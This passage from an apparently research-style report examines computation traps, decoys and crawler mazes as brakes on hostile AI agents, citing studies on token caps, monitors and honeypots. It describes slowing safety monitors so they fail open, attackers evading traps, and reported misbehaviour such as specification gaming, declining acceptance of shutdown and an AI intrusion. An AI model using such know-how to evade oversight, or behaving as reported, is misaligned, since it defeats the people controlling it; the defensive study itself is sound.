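| Token cap | Longest response at 100 tokens a second | Largest slowdown of a 3,000-token answer | Computing time taken by attacks | Fall in ordinary requests served |
|---|---|---|---|---|
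| 4,000 | 40 seconds | 1.3 times | 27.4% | 28.5% |
| 8,000 | 1 minute 20 seconds | 2.7 times | 43.0% | 34.1% |
| 16,000 | 2 minutes 40 seconds | 5.3 times | 57.2% | 44.7% |
| 32,000 | 5 minutes 20 seconds | 10.7 times | 64.3% | 49.8% |

*The caps are rounded to the nearest thousand.*

The ratio predicts the simulation's result at the lowest cap quite well. Short factual questions averaged 1,158 tokens in the main ReasoningBomb tests, so a 4,000-token response is about 3.5 times as long. If one request in ten is that long, attacks account for 0.35/(0.35 + 0.9), or about 28% of the tokens, and the simulation measured 27.4% of the computing time. At the highest cap the same calculation gives about 75%, well above the measured 64.3%, probably because many responses ended before they reached the limit.

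Even under the tightest of these caps, attackers could still use more than a quarter of the machine's capacity. A cap limits the damage from each request, but someone who can send many requests can still do a lot of harm.

### What limits cost

Lowering the token cap would weaken a trap further, but it also cuts off answers to hard questions. Chen and Li (2026), in *Decoupling Solving from Abstention*, gave two small open models a cap of about 4,000 tokens on two sets of mathematics problems. Without any help in finishing on time, the models ran out of tokens before reaching an answer on 88.0% to 99.2% of the problems.

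Software can end the reasoning early and leave room for an answer. On one of the sets, the larger model, Qwen3-8B, then answered 28.6% of problems correctly, up from 7.6%, but it also answered 10.6% incorrectly, up from 0.4%. An operator who acts on the answers might prefer no answer to a higher risk of a wrong one.

Further training reduces the loss of accuracy under a cap. After only 50 rounds of training with a cap, the larger model's share of correct answers rose by another 4.3 to 12.8 percentage points, depending on the problems and the cap. Chen and Li also had software withhold the answers that seemed least certain. On the harder set, with the 4,000-token cap, this reduced wrong answers from 30.3% of problems to 5.8%, but it also discarded some correct answers. If such methods work for larger models, operators will be able to accept tighter caps, so each trap will cause a shorter delay.

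(The wrong kind of training has the opposite effect. Suppose a correct answer earns a point, a wrong one loses a point, and running out of tokens earns nothing. A model that is right less than half the time then scores better by never finishing. Chen and Li found that models trained with such penalties ran out of tokens more often.)

It is hard to choose one limit for every task because nobody knows how difficult the next legitimate question will be. Gu and colleagues therefore prefer limits that adapt to difficulty. Adaptive limits may make traps somewhat more effective again, since a puzzle designed to take a long time may also appear to need a large budget.

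An agent can use a large number of tokens even when each response stays within the cap, because one job can take many responses. Suppose an agent takes 50 steps that normally use 3,000 tokens each. The job takes 150,000 tokens, or 25 minutes at 100 tokens a second. If every step instead reaches a 32,000-token cap, the job takes 1.6 million tokens and almost four and a half hours. At $10 per million tokens, the cost rises from $1.50 to $16.

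Eilon Cohen, quoted by the security company ReversingLabs, warns that one user request can set off dozens or hundreds of operations. Cohen recommends budgets for each user and session, and limits on an agent's steps and tool calls. In the example above, a session limit of 300,000 tokens would allow twice the normal total and end the runaway job during its tenth step, after 50 minutes.

A limit on one stage of a system may also leave the slowest stage unlimited. Gu and colleagues describe a defense for cameras that track moving objects. In one test its limits held, but 10.85 of the 10.94 seconds of delay came from an earlier stage that the limits did not cover.

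Limits on total use also harm some legitimate users. In another experiment that Gu and colleagues describe, attackers used many false identities to flood a cloud service, so a limit on each source did not limit the total. A shared limit on all unverified users cut the delay for the slowest 1% of legitimate requests from about 1.7 seconds to 85 milliseconds. But with that limit, the service rejected 52.1% of legitimate unverified requests, up from 2.8%.

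### Whoever sets the limit controls the delay

Despite these drawbacks, security guidance increasingly recommends limits on computation. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security, moved "unbounded consumption" from tenth to sixth in its 2026 list of the main risks for applications built on language models. According to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a summary by the security company Invicti, limiting the number of requests is no longer enough, and the list now calls for spending caps, cost controls that account for token use, and circuit breakers that cut off individual agents.

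OWASP's *Input threats*, a more detailed guide, recommends hard limits on each agent's or session's running time, memory, network traffic and tool use. Ordinary software outside the agent should enforce these limits, end the run when the agent exceeds one, and record what happened. The guide also recommends cumulative limits across a chain of tool calls, which address the 50-step problem.

Operators have financial reasons to use limits even without attacks. Gu and colleagues cite a method that estimates how many tokens each request will need and sends the request to a group of machines of the right size. Preparing every machine for the longest possible request can waste four to eight times as much capacity as this method.

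These limits weaken an input-based brake. The Hugging Face engineer could have chosen the puzzle but not the token cap, which whoever ran the intruding AI would have set. Under a 32,000-token cap, at 100 tokens a second, each puzzle would delay the agent by at most 5 minutes and 20 seconds before the harness could give it its next turn. Occupying a single copy for a 48-hour weekend would take at least 540 puzzles in a row. If the harness also limited each step to one minute, it would take at least 2,880.

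A puzzle might stall an agent for longer if the operator runs an open model on their own machines without any limits. But a stuck agent wastes that operator's time and money too, so after the first time they have a reason to fix the problem by adding a limit.

A token limit on a whole session could make the trap more effective. If the attacker's harness ends a session at 300,000 tokens, ten responses that reach the per-response cap are enough to end it. The puzzle would then cause a real stop, but only because the attacker's own software enforces the session limit, and only until the attacker starts a new session.

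If the person who wants to stop the AI also runs its harness, they can lower the limit directly and don't need a puzzle. The limit applies to every request that passes through that software and stays in place until someone raises it. OWASP's guide recommends this kind of containment for a compromised agent and says it should not depend on the agent's cooperation.

A limit on the rate of requests would slow an agent rather than stop it. OWASP gives the example of an attack that needs 10,000 interactions with a model. At one interaction a minute, the attack takes about seven days, which gives people time to notice it. The limit has to cover all copies of the agent together, because an agent that can start 20 sessions, each allowed one request a minute, could finish in a little over eight hours.

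A preset limit also works before anyone recognizes an emergency. During the July intrusion, a brake that someone at OpenAI had to decide to use would have come too late. A limit on each session's total tokens or running time could have ended some of that activity automatically, though a low limit would also have interrupted legitimate tests.

However, token use is a poor measure of damage. A command that deletes a database may take only 20 tokens, well within any practical cap. OWASP warns that resource limits "do not prevent all harm within the allocated budget." The reasoning allowances in OpenAI's evaluation did not prevent the break-in at Hugging Face.

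## When extra computation stops a whole system

A model is usually one part of a larger system, and the other parts may keep working while the model computes. An input that makes the model many times slower can therefore have little effect on the whole job.

Gu and colleagues give a formula for the difference. Suppose a job normally takes a time T, and one component accounts for a fraction f of it. An input makes that component A times slower and leaves the rest alone. If the components run one after another, the job now takes (1 − f)T + AfT. Dividing by T gives:

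whole-system factor = 1 + f(A − 1)

For example, if an agent spends a quarter of its time reasoning and the rest waiting for its tools, f is 0.25. If a puzzle makes the reasoning take seven times as long, A is 7, and the whole job takes 1 + 0.25 × 6 = 2.5 times as long.

If the job has to finish within a time D, it is late only when

A > 1 + (D/T − 1)/f

If the agent is allowed three times the normal time, D/T is 3. With f still at 0.25, A must exceed 1 + 2/0.25 = 9 for the agent to run late, so the agent in the example still finishes on time.

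Unlike a self-driving car, an intruder may have no built-in deadline, so the defenders have to create one. Suppose a break-in normally takes two hours and the engineer needs six hours to change every password. The trap gives the engineer enough time only if it makes the whole break-in take more than three times as long.

That would be hard to achieve with one planted file, which may affect only one step. If the agent takes 50 equal steps, each step is 2% of the job, and the trap would have to slow the affected step by a factor of more than 101. The table compares the slowdown needed with what a trap could achieve under a 32,000-token cap, assuming an ordinary answer takes 3,000 tokens and time rises in proportion to tokens.

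| Share of the job that the trap slows | Slowdown of that part needed to triple the job | Length of the whole job if that part reaches the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 times | 10.7 times normal |
| 50% | 5 times | 5.8 times normal |
| 25% | 9 times | 3.4 times normal |
| 10% | 21 times | 2.0 times normal |
| 2% | 101 times | 1.2 times normal |

### Six conditions for a system failure

Gu and colleagues list six conditions that determine whether a slow component causes the whole system to fail. Much of their evidence comes from research on self-driving cars, some of which has measured the effects on the car as well as on the model.

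In the formula, f is the component's share of the critical path, the chain of steps that determines when the job finishes. An attack called SlowTrack made object tracking, the software that follows objects from one camera frame to the next, 453.8 times slower on average, and the whole camera system 28.4 times slower. By the formula, tracking would normally take about 6% of the system's time.

Slowing one component may not delay work that runs in parallel with it. If an agent starts copying a database and then opens the trap, the copying continues while the model reasons.

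Headroom is the gap between the slowdown an attack can reach and the slowdown the system can tolerate. An object detector can propose only a limited number of candidate objects, which limits the slowdown. One evaluation concluded that a graphics processor could always remove the duplicates among them within the 100 to 500 milliseconds allowed, so even a perfect attack on that step would not make the system miss its deadline. A token cap also limits how much a language model can be slowed. In the example that needed a slowdown of more than 9, a 32,000-token cap allows 10.7, which is barely enough. A 16,000-token cap allows only 5.3, so no puzzle could slow the model enough.

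Existing caps also change how a system fails, because one that reaches its limit may cut an answer short, drop data or refuse a request instead of finishing late. In a test of AESOP, an attack on chains of several models, one chain was given realistic limits. Its operator had to choose between processing 0.006 inputs a second instead of 0.578 and discarding 96.7% of the data. Either outcome would nearly stop useful work, though the attack had to be designed around the way the models were connected.

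Some delays accumulate. SlowTrack creates false objects that the tracking software stores and must compare with every later frame. The average number of stored objects rose from 20.5 to 1,677.7. Similarly, a large file in an agent's context can add computation to later steps until the harness removes it.

When requests share a server, a modest increase in work can cause long waits. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, the average time from arrival to completion is the time needed to serve one request divided by (1 − the fraction of time the server is busy). If the server is busy 45% of the time, the average is 1.8 times the service time. If demand doubles, the server is busy 90% of the time and the average rises to 10 times the service time.

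An attack called GateDrain slowed a service in which small devices send their difficult cases to a shared cloud model. It lowered the devices' confidence in their answers to almost every input, which increased demand on the cloud by a factor of 2.16. In the main simulation, the 99th-percentile delay for other users' requests grew about tenfold.

Finally, the outcome depends on what the system does when a result arrives late. In simulated driving, the SlowTrack attack caused crashes in about 95% of runs, compared with about 30% for earlier attacks. A car programmed to pull over when its camera processing falls behind might respond to the same delay by ending its journey early instead of crashing.

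An agent's harness makes a similar choice when the model takes too long. It can wait, try again, skip the step or shut the agent down. Someone using an agent to attack a company would have little reason to build a harness that shuts the agent down after one late answer.

### Who waits for the server

The server simulation by Liu and colleagues shows why shared resources are a problem for a brake. The simulated server ran one copy of a model on eight graphics processors. Each request used all eight, and the server handled requests in order of arrival.

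With a cap of about 32,000 tokens, the server answered 8.52 ordinary requests a minute when the traffic contained none of ReasoningBomb's puzzles, and 4.28 when one request in ten was a puzzle. The puzzles took 20.7% of the computing time when they made up 1% of the traffic, 48.3% at 5%, and 64.3% at 10%.

The server kept running, but the puzzles harmed other people asking ordinary questions, who had to wait behind them. If an intruding agent used the same server, its requests would wait too, but no longer than everyone else's.

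The setup probably exaggerates the effect on a commercial service, which usually processes many requests together. Gu and colleagues cite experiments on servers of that kind in which long outputs alone mattered less than attacks on the scheduler and the memory that requests share. The simulation was also small, with 100 ordinary questions and 10 malicious prompts. (One sign of noise is that the server did better without an attack at the 32,000-token cap than at the 16,000-token cap, where it answered 7.89 requests a minute.)

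A provider could protect its customers by giving the trapped agent its own hardware or a lower priority. But to do either, the provider must be able to identify the agent's requests, in which case it can also refuse them.

### Tools that keep an agent busy

An agent's tools can keep it working beyond the limit on a single response. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) changed the text that tools show to an agent, but not the tools' real function, so that the agent made a series of long calls to a tool before it received the result. They tested this on six language models in a simulated environment, using tasks that normally need one tool.

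The largest increase was 658-fold, for Mistral Large, which normally wrote 87 tokens per task and wrote 57,255 with the altered tools. The smallest was 65.5-fold, for Seed-32B, which went from 1,298 tokens to 85,037. Seed-32B still wrote about 50% more than Mistral Large with the altered tools, because its ordinary tasks took more tokens. At 100 tokens a second, Seed-32B would take about 14 minutes to write 85,037 tokens.

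Each response could contain at most 16,384 tokens, so these totals required several responses.

The delay usually didn't stop the agents from completing their tasks. Depending on the model and the set of tasks, they both made the long series of calls and completed the task in 76% to 96% of cases, compared with a completion rate of 84% to 100% with unaltered tools.

Other work on the same machine was affected more. An ordinary workload running alongside the agents lost about half its speed on average, and 64.6% in one case. The hidden puzzles from OverThink had little effect on that workload in the same test, apparently because they did not keep the machine busy long enough.

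Limits on a session's total tokens or tool calls reduced the extra computation but did not prevent the attack. The agent used much of the remaining tokens or calls and often still finished the task.

A defender who runs a tool that an intruder depends on could in principle delay the intruder this way. The defender could also turn the tool off, which uses no extra computation and does not depend on how the model responds.

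### Agents that call other agents

Extra work can spread through a network of agents. Gu and colleagues describe an attack, Mobius Injection, in which one piece of injected text causes agents to keep making calls for more work. A single agent made up to 51 times as many calls as usual. Across several agents, the 95th-percentile response time, which only the slowest 5% of requests exceed, grew by up to 229 times.

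This seems to have an advantage over a planted puzzle, since one input affects more than one agent. But the work spreads along the connections between agents, so it may reach agents that are doing something useful for someone else. It would not affect copies of the hostile agent that aren't connected to the first one. The extra calls are also actions, so an agent in this state may be doing more in the world than before.

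### Slowing the monitor

Many operators use a second model as a safety monitor, which reads what an agent receives or proposes to do and blocks anything that looks dangerous. A monitor that reasons before it decides has the same weakness as the agent. In attacks that Gu and colleagues cite, malicious text multiplied monitors' token use by 13 to 63 and their response time by up to 148.

A puzzle meant for an agent could accidentally slow down its monitor too, because the monitor may have to read whatever the agent reads. If several agents share one monitor, a puzzle meant for one of them could delay the checks on all the others.

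The effect depends on the operator's rule for late checks. Some systems fail closed, which means the agent cannot act until the monitor approves. A puzzle that slows the monitor then works as a brake, although it also holds up harmless agents. Other systems fail open and let the agent continue if no verdict arrives in time. In that case the puzzle removes a safeguard. If it occupies the monitor for ten minutes and the agent for two, the agent can act unchecked for eight minutes.

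Monitors may also miss the problem. In the tool experiments, two models trained to judge safety read the complete record of each run and flagged fewer than 3% of the attacks. These models check for dangerous content, but the records showed only an ordinary task done in a long way that used far more computation than necessary.

### Whether longer reasoning makes a model more accurate

The delay from a puzzle would be more valuable if long reasoning left the model less capable of harm or less inclined to it.

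Longer reasoning usually helps models solve difficult problems, but not always. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, built tasks on which accuracy falls as reasoning gets longer. In one, a model reads that someone has an apple and an orange, followed by some irrelevant probabilities, and has to say how many fruits the person has. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but only 85% to 90% accurate when it reasoned at length. When the question contained five distractions, DeepSeek R1 was right in 70% of its shortest answers and 30% of its longest.

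The models' written reasoning suggests this happened because they identified the simple answer, then went back to the irrelevant material and tried to use it. On ordinary arithmetic tests, accuracy stayed high however long the models reasoned.

Later work found similar effects. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) reports that extra reasoning brings diminishing benefits, and links long reasoning to models abandoning correct answers. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) distinguishes this harmful overthinking from verbose overthinking, which wastes computation but leaves the answer unchanged.

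*Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (Zhou, Rong and Lin, 2026) attributes some of the reported decline in accuracy to how researchers calculate it. Many studies plot the accuracy of only the attempts still running at each length. Suppose four attempts are running and three have the right answer. If two of those three finish, leaving one right and one wrong, accuracy falls from 75% to 50% even though no answer has changed.

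They separated this effect from real changes in accuracy in six reasoning models on mathematics problems. For one model with 7 billion parameters, accuracy rose by 20.0 percentage points among attempts that continued from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens. But the average also lost 24.4 points because it no longer included the attempts that had finished, which were more often correct. The published curve would show only the net fall of 4.4 points.

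The real losses were small. When a 1.5-billion-parameter model already had the right answer, making it continue reduced its accuracy by 3.6 points on average, and a few problems accounted for most of the drop. This does not undermine the result about apples and oranges, because Gema and colleagues compared the same questions at each length, but it suggests that such losses are unusual outside tasks designed to cause them.

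Another experiment suggests that it is hard to confuse an agent with misleading text if it has time to keep reasoning. The researchers inserted a false correction into the model's reasoning at points where it had the right answer. The model was right only 32.2% of the time when it had to answer immediately, but 93.6% of the time when it could keep reasoning, almost the same as without the false correction.

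### Whether it makes a model safer

The evidence on behavior is more mixed. Gema and colleagues also asked models about being switched off. With more reasoning, the share of Claude Sonnet 4's answers that accepted being switched off fell from 60% to 47%. The share rose from 72% to 76% for OpenAI's o3 and barely changed for DeepSeek R1. On most of the other safety questions, no model showed a clear trend. The questions were multiple-choice, and Claude often wondered in its reasoning whether its stated preference was real, so its answers are weak evidence of whether it would resist a shutdown.

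*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) examined what models did as well as what they said. Specification gaming means scoring well on a task in a way its designers did not intend. In one of the study's eight settings, a model has to summarize several articles but finds that one file is empty, and it can earn full marks by inventing a summary. The study varied the amount of reasoning for six models, and all six gamed their tasks more often at high effort than at low effort. The difference was within the margin of error for three of them, and every model had at least one setting where more reasoning reduced the gaming.

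Honesty, by contrast, tends to increase with more reasoning. In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between an honest option and a deceptive one when honesty meant losing something, such as a raise. The models chose the honest option more often when they reasoned first, and the effect generally grew as the reasoning got longer, from 1 to 64 sentences in most tests.

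The content of the reasoning did not fully explain this. Another model that read the reasoning was barely better than chance at recognizing when it would end in a deceptive choice. The researchers found that rewording the question or adding random noise inside the network changed many deceptive choices to honest ones but rarely changed honest choices. They suggest that long deliberation acts like the noise and tends to move the model toward its more stable answer. If that is right, the benefit depends on the stable answer being the honest one, which may no longer be true of a model trained for hacking.

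A preliminary experiment in *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026) is also evidence for allowing more reasoning. Instructions to put profit first made OpenAI's o4-mini act about 20 percentage points more permissively at low and default reasoning effort, but only 3 points more at high effort. The experiment had only ten trials for each combination of conditions, and three of the five models had resisted the instructions in the main experiment.

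Longer reasoning can also make a model harder to predict. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) divided models' errors into a consistent part, where a model repeats the same wrong answer, and a random part, where its wrong answers vary between attempts. Among repeated attempts at the same question, those with longer than usual reasoning were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were substantially more random. The same was true of programming agents that took more steps than usual.

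Giving models a larger reasoning budget, by contrast, slightly reduced the random share for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. So length alone may not cause the inconsistency, and models may instead take longer when their reasoning has already gone wrong. Either explanation is a problem for an emergency brake, because people need to know what state the system will be in when the delay ends.

All of these experiments made a model reason longer about the question it was answering, but a trap would make it reason longer about something else. An agent that spends five minutes on a Sudoku isn't reconsidering the break-in during that time, so even the improvement in honesty might not carry over to traps.

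## Trials against AI hacking agents and web crawlers

Tracebit's October 2026 study comes closest to directly testing computation traps on an agent during a break-in. Tracebit sells such defenses and ran the tests itself, so it had a commercial interest in the result. It ran 773 simulated break-ins with seven models in a controlled environment on Amazon's cloud service. Each agent started with an account that had few permissions and had two hours to reach any of nine objectives, which involved reading protected data, running code or gaining wider permissions.

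Tracebit tested nine kinds of trap separately and then all together. Some create work, such as encrypted decoy material that takes real effort to crack, or a slow service that makes the agent wait and retry. Others mislead the agent about what is worth attacking. (Tracebit first used its name for these traps, "Context Bombs", for refusal triggers, which work differently.)

For comparison, the agents also attacked the same environment without the nine traps. It had the same real weaknesses and already contained canaries. *Optional Traps* (2026) points out that few studies of decoys make such a comparison. If a defender adds decoys and fixes a weakness at the same time, nobody can tell which change kept the attacker out.

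### Delay without prevention

GLM 5.3, a Chinese model, took an average of 4.0 minutes to reach its first objective. When Tracebit added the encrypted decoys, the average rose to 31.2 minutes. This gave the defender about 27 extra minutes, but GLM still reached an objective in all ten runs with the decoys, just as it had without them.

Agents delayed in this way probably spend much of the added time waiting for cracking programs and slow services, rather than reasoning. With all nine traps in place, runs lasted 2.8 to 8.9 times as long as normal, depending on the model, but the model's cost rose to only 1.6 to 3.9 times the normal amount. Runs of Astra, an OpenAI model, went from 9 minutes to 81, while their average cost went from $5.55 to $21.77, which is less than half as much per minute.

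A token cap would do little to reduce that kind of delay, because a model generates no tokens while it waits. A time limit on each command would shorten the delay.

### Deception did more than exhaustion

The traps had a much larger effect on success when Tracebit used all nine together.

| Measure | Without the nine traps | With all nine |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that reached an objective, seven models | 70 of 71 | 13 of 70 |
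| Runs that reached one within five minutes | 41 of 71 | 0 of 70 |
| Objectives per run, seven models | 2.48 | 0.23 |
| Model spending per objective, six models | $1.33 | $31.10 |
| Objectives per run, Astra | 2.4 | 1.1 |

*The spending row leaves out GPT-5.6 Cyber, for which two cost records were incomplete.*

Most of the 23-fold rise in spending per objective comes from agents reaching fewer objectives. Objectives per run fell about elevenfold across the seven models, which implies that spending per run only about doubled. An agent that gives up after a minute and reaches nothing also raises spending per objective, so the rise does not by itself show exhaustion.

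A successful defense can need little computation. Tracebit planted a fake security report that labeled the real targets as canaries. Without traps, four models (GPT-5.6 Cyber, Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek) reached an objective in 39 of 40 runs. With only the fake report added, they did so in 2 of 40. Some agents treated the warning as true and stopped early, leaving real weaknesses unexploited.

That is a better result than the encrypted decoys achieved with GLM. The decoys keep an agent busy, whereas the report persuades it that there is nothing safe to do. Tracebit similarly considers it useful to waste an attacker's resources, but more important to keep the attacker from its objective, because some attackers have plenty of time and money.

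As an emergency brake, the fake report is limited because it protects only the targets it names, and only from agents that believe it. An agent that gives up on one network keeps running and can move on to another.

### The models that got through

With all nine traps in place, the four models that had believed the report failed in all 40 of their runs. Of the other three, GLM reached an objective in 2 of 10 runs, Anthropic's Opus in 3, and Astra in 8. Tracebit has generally found that more capable models are harder to deceive. This is a drawback for an emergency brake, which should work at least as well on more capable models.

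Running many copies would again help the attacker. Suppose GLM's true success rate against all nine traps is 20%. If ten copies attack independently, the chance that at least one succeeds within two hours is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. With Astra's 80% success rate, two copies would raise the chance to 96%.

These rates are rough because Tracebit ran each combination of model and traps only about ten times. Eight successes in ten runs are compatible with a true rate from about 44% to 97%. A model with a true success rate of 25% would fail all ten runs about 6% of the time.

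Tracebit also excluded runs that ended in a refusal, a block by the model's provider or a technical failure, so that it wouldn't take credit for stopping an agent that would never have attacked. But if a trap made a model refuse, the exclusion would hide that success. The figures therefore describe agents that keep going, which are the ones an emergency brake would have to stop.

### Endless folders and circular clues

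The idea of giving a hacking agent an endless task dates from at least 2024, when *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese) presented a system called Mantis. Mantis sets up a decoy service that looks easy to break into. When an agent breaks in, Mantis adds hidden instructions to the decoy's reply. In one version, the instructions are meant to make the agent run a program that gives the defender control of the attacker's machine. In the other, they are meant to lead the agent into a tarpit, a fake file system that generates new folders whenever the agent opens one.

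The trap appears only after someone has exploited the decoy, so ordinary visitors should never see it. This is an advantage over a puzzle left in a shared file.

Pasquini and colleagues tested the tarpit on three hacking agents running on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Without a defense, the agents broke into the target in 134 of the 150 comparable runs. With the tarpit, they did so in 5 of 150, and in 143 runs they were still exploring folders when the test ended.

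The researchers describe this exploration as endless, but they stopped every attack after 30 rounds. That is much longer than an undefended break-in, which took about 5.6 rounds on average, though it is still a limit the researchers chose, like the token caps in the work on "infinite thinking". The target machines were also among the easiest that the training service Hack The Box offers. Pasquini and colleagues chose them because an agent with an easy way in has less reason to fall for a decoy.

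The tarpit can also run up the attacker's bill by returning thousands of folder names at once for the model to read. How much this costs depends on the agent's harness. One agent put the results of several recent actions back into every new prompt, so its costs rose steeply. Another summarized them first and cost less to run. The cheapest cut off any text beyond a fixed length. An attacker can therefore avoid much of the expense through ordinary changes to the harness, without making the model any harder to fool.

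The following year, *Cloak, Honey, Trap* presented 15 techniques for defenders, each meant to do one or more of the following: stop an agent, delay it or detect it. One of the stopping techniques is a loop of files, each of which directs the agent to the next for the password. Some models, including GPT-4o, recognized the loop but went through it again to "double check" that they hadn't missed anything. An agent called PentestGPT, running on GPT-4o, began to hallucinate hidden files after three rounds and hidden passwords after eight.

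A loop like this can trap an agent without a long reasoning trace, because the agent keeps taking steps, each of which can be short. A limit on the number of steps would end the loop. The imagined passwords are a more worrying problem for an emergency brake, because an agent that leaves the loop may act on them.

The researchers produced the largest slowdown in the study by luring PentestGPT into listing more than 2,000 files. Because the list stayed in the agent's history, every later step took 60 times as long. This result comes from one agent with an inefficient memory, and shortening the history should remove most of the delay.

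Large amounts of irrelevant material can also mislead a model without slowing it much. In another test, PentestGPT's list had one obviously valuable task, and the researchers gradually added useless ones. After about 60 additions, or 10,000 tokens, it chose the valuable task only about 20% of the time, even though that task was still in its input. Reading 10,000 tokens takes little computation compared with the traps described earlier.

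In the main result of *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, PentestGPT with GPT-4o failed to break into any of 11 test machines when each held ten traps. The researchers call this a 100% success rate for the traps. However, the agent had also failed to break into four of the 11 in three attempts without traps, so the traps could have made a difference on only seven.

### Attackers who know about the traps

The researchers then added a warning about the defenses to the attacking agent's instructions, which reduced the traps' success rate from about 84% to 1%. But the agent also rejected 94% of harmless material, which would make it nearly useless as an attacker.

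A combination of several detectors did better. The traps then worked 14.19% of the time, and the agent rejected 25% of harmless material. The researchers argue that this is still good for the defender because an intruder meets many traps. Over ten traps, the chance of falling for at least one is:

1 − (1 − 0.1419)^10 ≈ 78%

The calculation assumes that the traps succeed or fail independently, but a detector that recognizes one trap will probably recognize others like it. For most of the techniques, the researchers counted an agent as "falling for" a trap when false information got into its notes. An agent with false notes can still complete its attack, so 78% is not the probability of stopping it.

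Some of the traps also worked better when they relied only on plausible false information. Adding explicit hidden instructions generally lowered the success rate, because models or their providers detected the manipulation.

### Decoys that change as the agent explores

The models in those two studies are now old, but newer trials suggest that decoys still attract AI agents. The security company Horizon3.ai compared 10,962 decisions by 21 models with the choices of 47 human security testers. Its account of the results, *Hacking the Hackers* (2026), concludes that deception still works on AI attackers, but for different reasons than it works on people. (Horizon3.ai, too, sells security products.)

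Agents can keep acting on a trap after saying they have recognized it, a finding that *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) attributes to the same research team. In Tracebit's tests, GLM wrote "The treadmill MUST end somewhere" while working on one of the time-wasting traps.

Several research groups have tried to hold agents longer by building the decoy as the agents explore it. *AgentSnare* (2026) scores delay, diversion and defusal separately, which most studies don't. Its defense scored 49.9% on delay, 57.2% on diversion and 89.5% on defusal against four attacker models and 15 vulnerable web applications. None of the attackers compromised a real target in three attempts. Delay scored lowest, so here too a defense could protect its targets well without holding the attacker for especially long.

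*AgentTrap* (2026) had a weaker effect. Eight hacking agents faced a web application with one real weakness and a separate decoy that adapted its responses to them. They exploited the real weakness in 95.8% of runs without the decoy and in 79.2% with it. In 18.8% of runs, the decoy also got the agent to reveal its API key, a kind of password it used to reach its model. This may be more useful than the delay, because a provider that receives the key can find the account and shut it down, which would stop the agent.

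The defense in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* relies less on the agent's choices. Before deployment, a language model uses the application's source code to plan decoys. Once a visitor's behavior confirms that it is an attacker, a router sends all of the visitor's later requests to an isolated copy of the application. In one set of experiments, all confirmed successful attacks took place on the copy.

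However clever an agent is, it cannot reach the original from inside the copy, provided the router has identified it correctly. One likely reason AgentTrap had a smaller effect is that agents could still reach its real weakness. Like the token cap, the router is ordinary software that works whether or not the model has been deceived, but only the router belongs to the defender.

### Mazes for web crawlers

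Website owners have run a much larger trial of endless content. AI companies collect training data with crawlers, programs that download web pages and follow their links. In January 2025 a pseudonymous programmer released Nepenthes, which traps crawlers in pages that load slowly and link only to more such pages. According to 404 Media's *Developer Creates Infinite Maze That Traps AI Training Bots*, the programmer said that bots, including Google's, had already requested the pages millions of times.

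*Feeding the Crawlers* (Silvers, 2026) reports traffic to a different maze, an invented company's website with tens of billions of possible addresses. The site served a billion requests in five months, an average of about 77 a second. Alibaba's crawler made 248 million of them, OpenAI's GPTBot 151 million, Tencent's crawler 97 million and Anthropic's ClaudeBot 63 million. Google's main crawler made about 20,000, though its mobile version made 5.5 million.

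A crawler can therefore request many worthless pages without anyone at the company stopping it. But none of these companies stopped collecting data elsewhere. The creator of Nepenthes told 404 Media that the crawlers download links from large parts of the internet at the same time. A maze occupies only some of their capacity.

A typical crawler also does little reasoning. It downloads a page, finds the links and downloads those, which doesn't require a language model. The maze uses up bandwidth and storage, so its success is weak evidence about whether a reasoning model would stay in one. Crawlers may also be able to learn to leave. The United Nations University mentions a report that OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot, had escaped from Nepenthes, but its 151 million visits to Silvers' site suggest that it had no general defense against mazes.

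A maze also takes computing and network capacity to run. Silvers chose not to slow the crawlers down, and at one point Alibaba's crawlers overwhelmed the server. Traffic peaked at about 1,500 requests a second, and the maze was running on capacity that a supporter had donated.

Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of the world's websites, offers a more controlled version to all customers, including those on its free plan. *Trapping misbehaving bots in an AI Labyrinth* (2025) describes hidden links to pages that a language model wrote in advance. Only suspected crawlers receive the links. Cloudflare prefers this to blocking because blocking a crawler alerts its owner to change tactics. Cloudflare's *AI Labyrinth* guide, updated in August 2026, still describes a maze of never-ending links.

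The announcement contains no measurement of how much time or money crawlers lose in the maze. It also describes using the maze to identify bots. Human visitors can't see the links, and nobody would read four pages deep into irrelevant text, so Cloudflare can be confident that any visitor that does is a bot. It adds the bot to its list of known offenders and can recognize it on other websites. This use doesn't depend on how long the crawler stays in the maze.

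### Gates that charge for entry

Another approach is to make every visitor do some computation before entering a website. Anubis, a free program for website owners, uses proof of work, a computation that is slow to do but quick to check. In a typical proof-of-work puzzle, the visitor's browser must find a number whose checksum, written in binary, starts with k zeros. Each guess succeeds with probability 1/2^k, so the browser needs 2^k guesses on average, and the server checks the answer with a single calculation. If k is 20, the browser needs about a million guesses, which takes about one second at a million guesses a second.

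This takes a single visitor very little computation, but a crawler that wants millions of pages may have to repeat it millions of times. However, the browser's processor does the work without involving the language model, and an agent that controls a real browser passes the check as a person would.

In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) sent six AI web agents to websites behind Anubis, visual puzzles, Cloudflare's blocking tools and combinations of these. They left out AI Labyrinth because it doesn't try to block bots. An agent passed if it filled in and submitted a form, and some agents got past every defense. The researchers could tell all six agents apart from humans by technical traces in their connections and browsers, so identifying an agent was easier than keeping it out.

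A gate can also target the model itself. In *Throttling Web Agents Using Reasoning Gates*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) adapted the idea behind their OverThink decoys into an entry requirement for websites. The website lets an agent in only if it solves word puzzles that take several steps of reasoning and general knowledge. The agent can't skip the puzzles as irrelevant, as some models did to escape OverThink.

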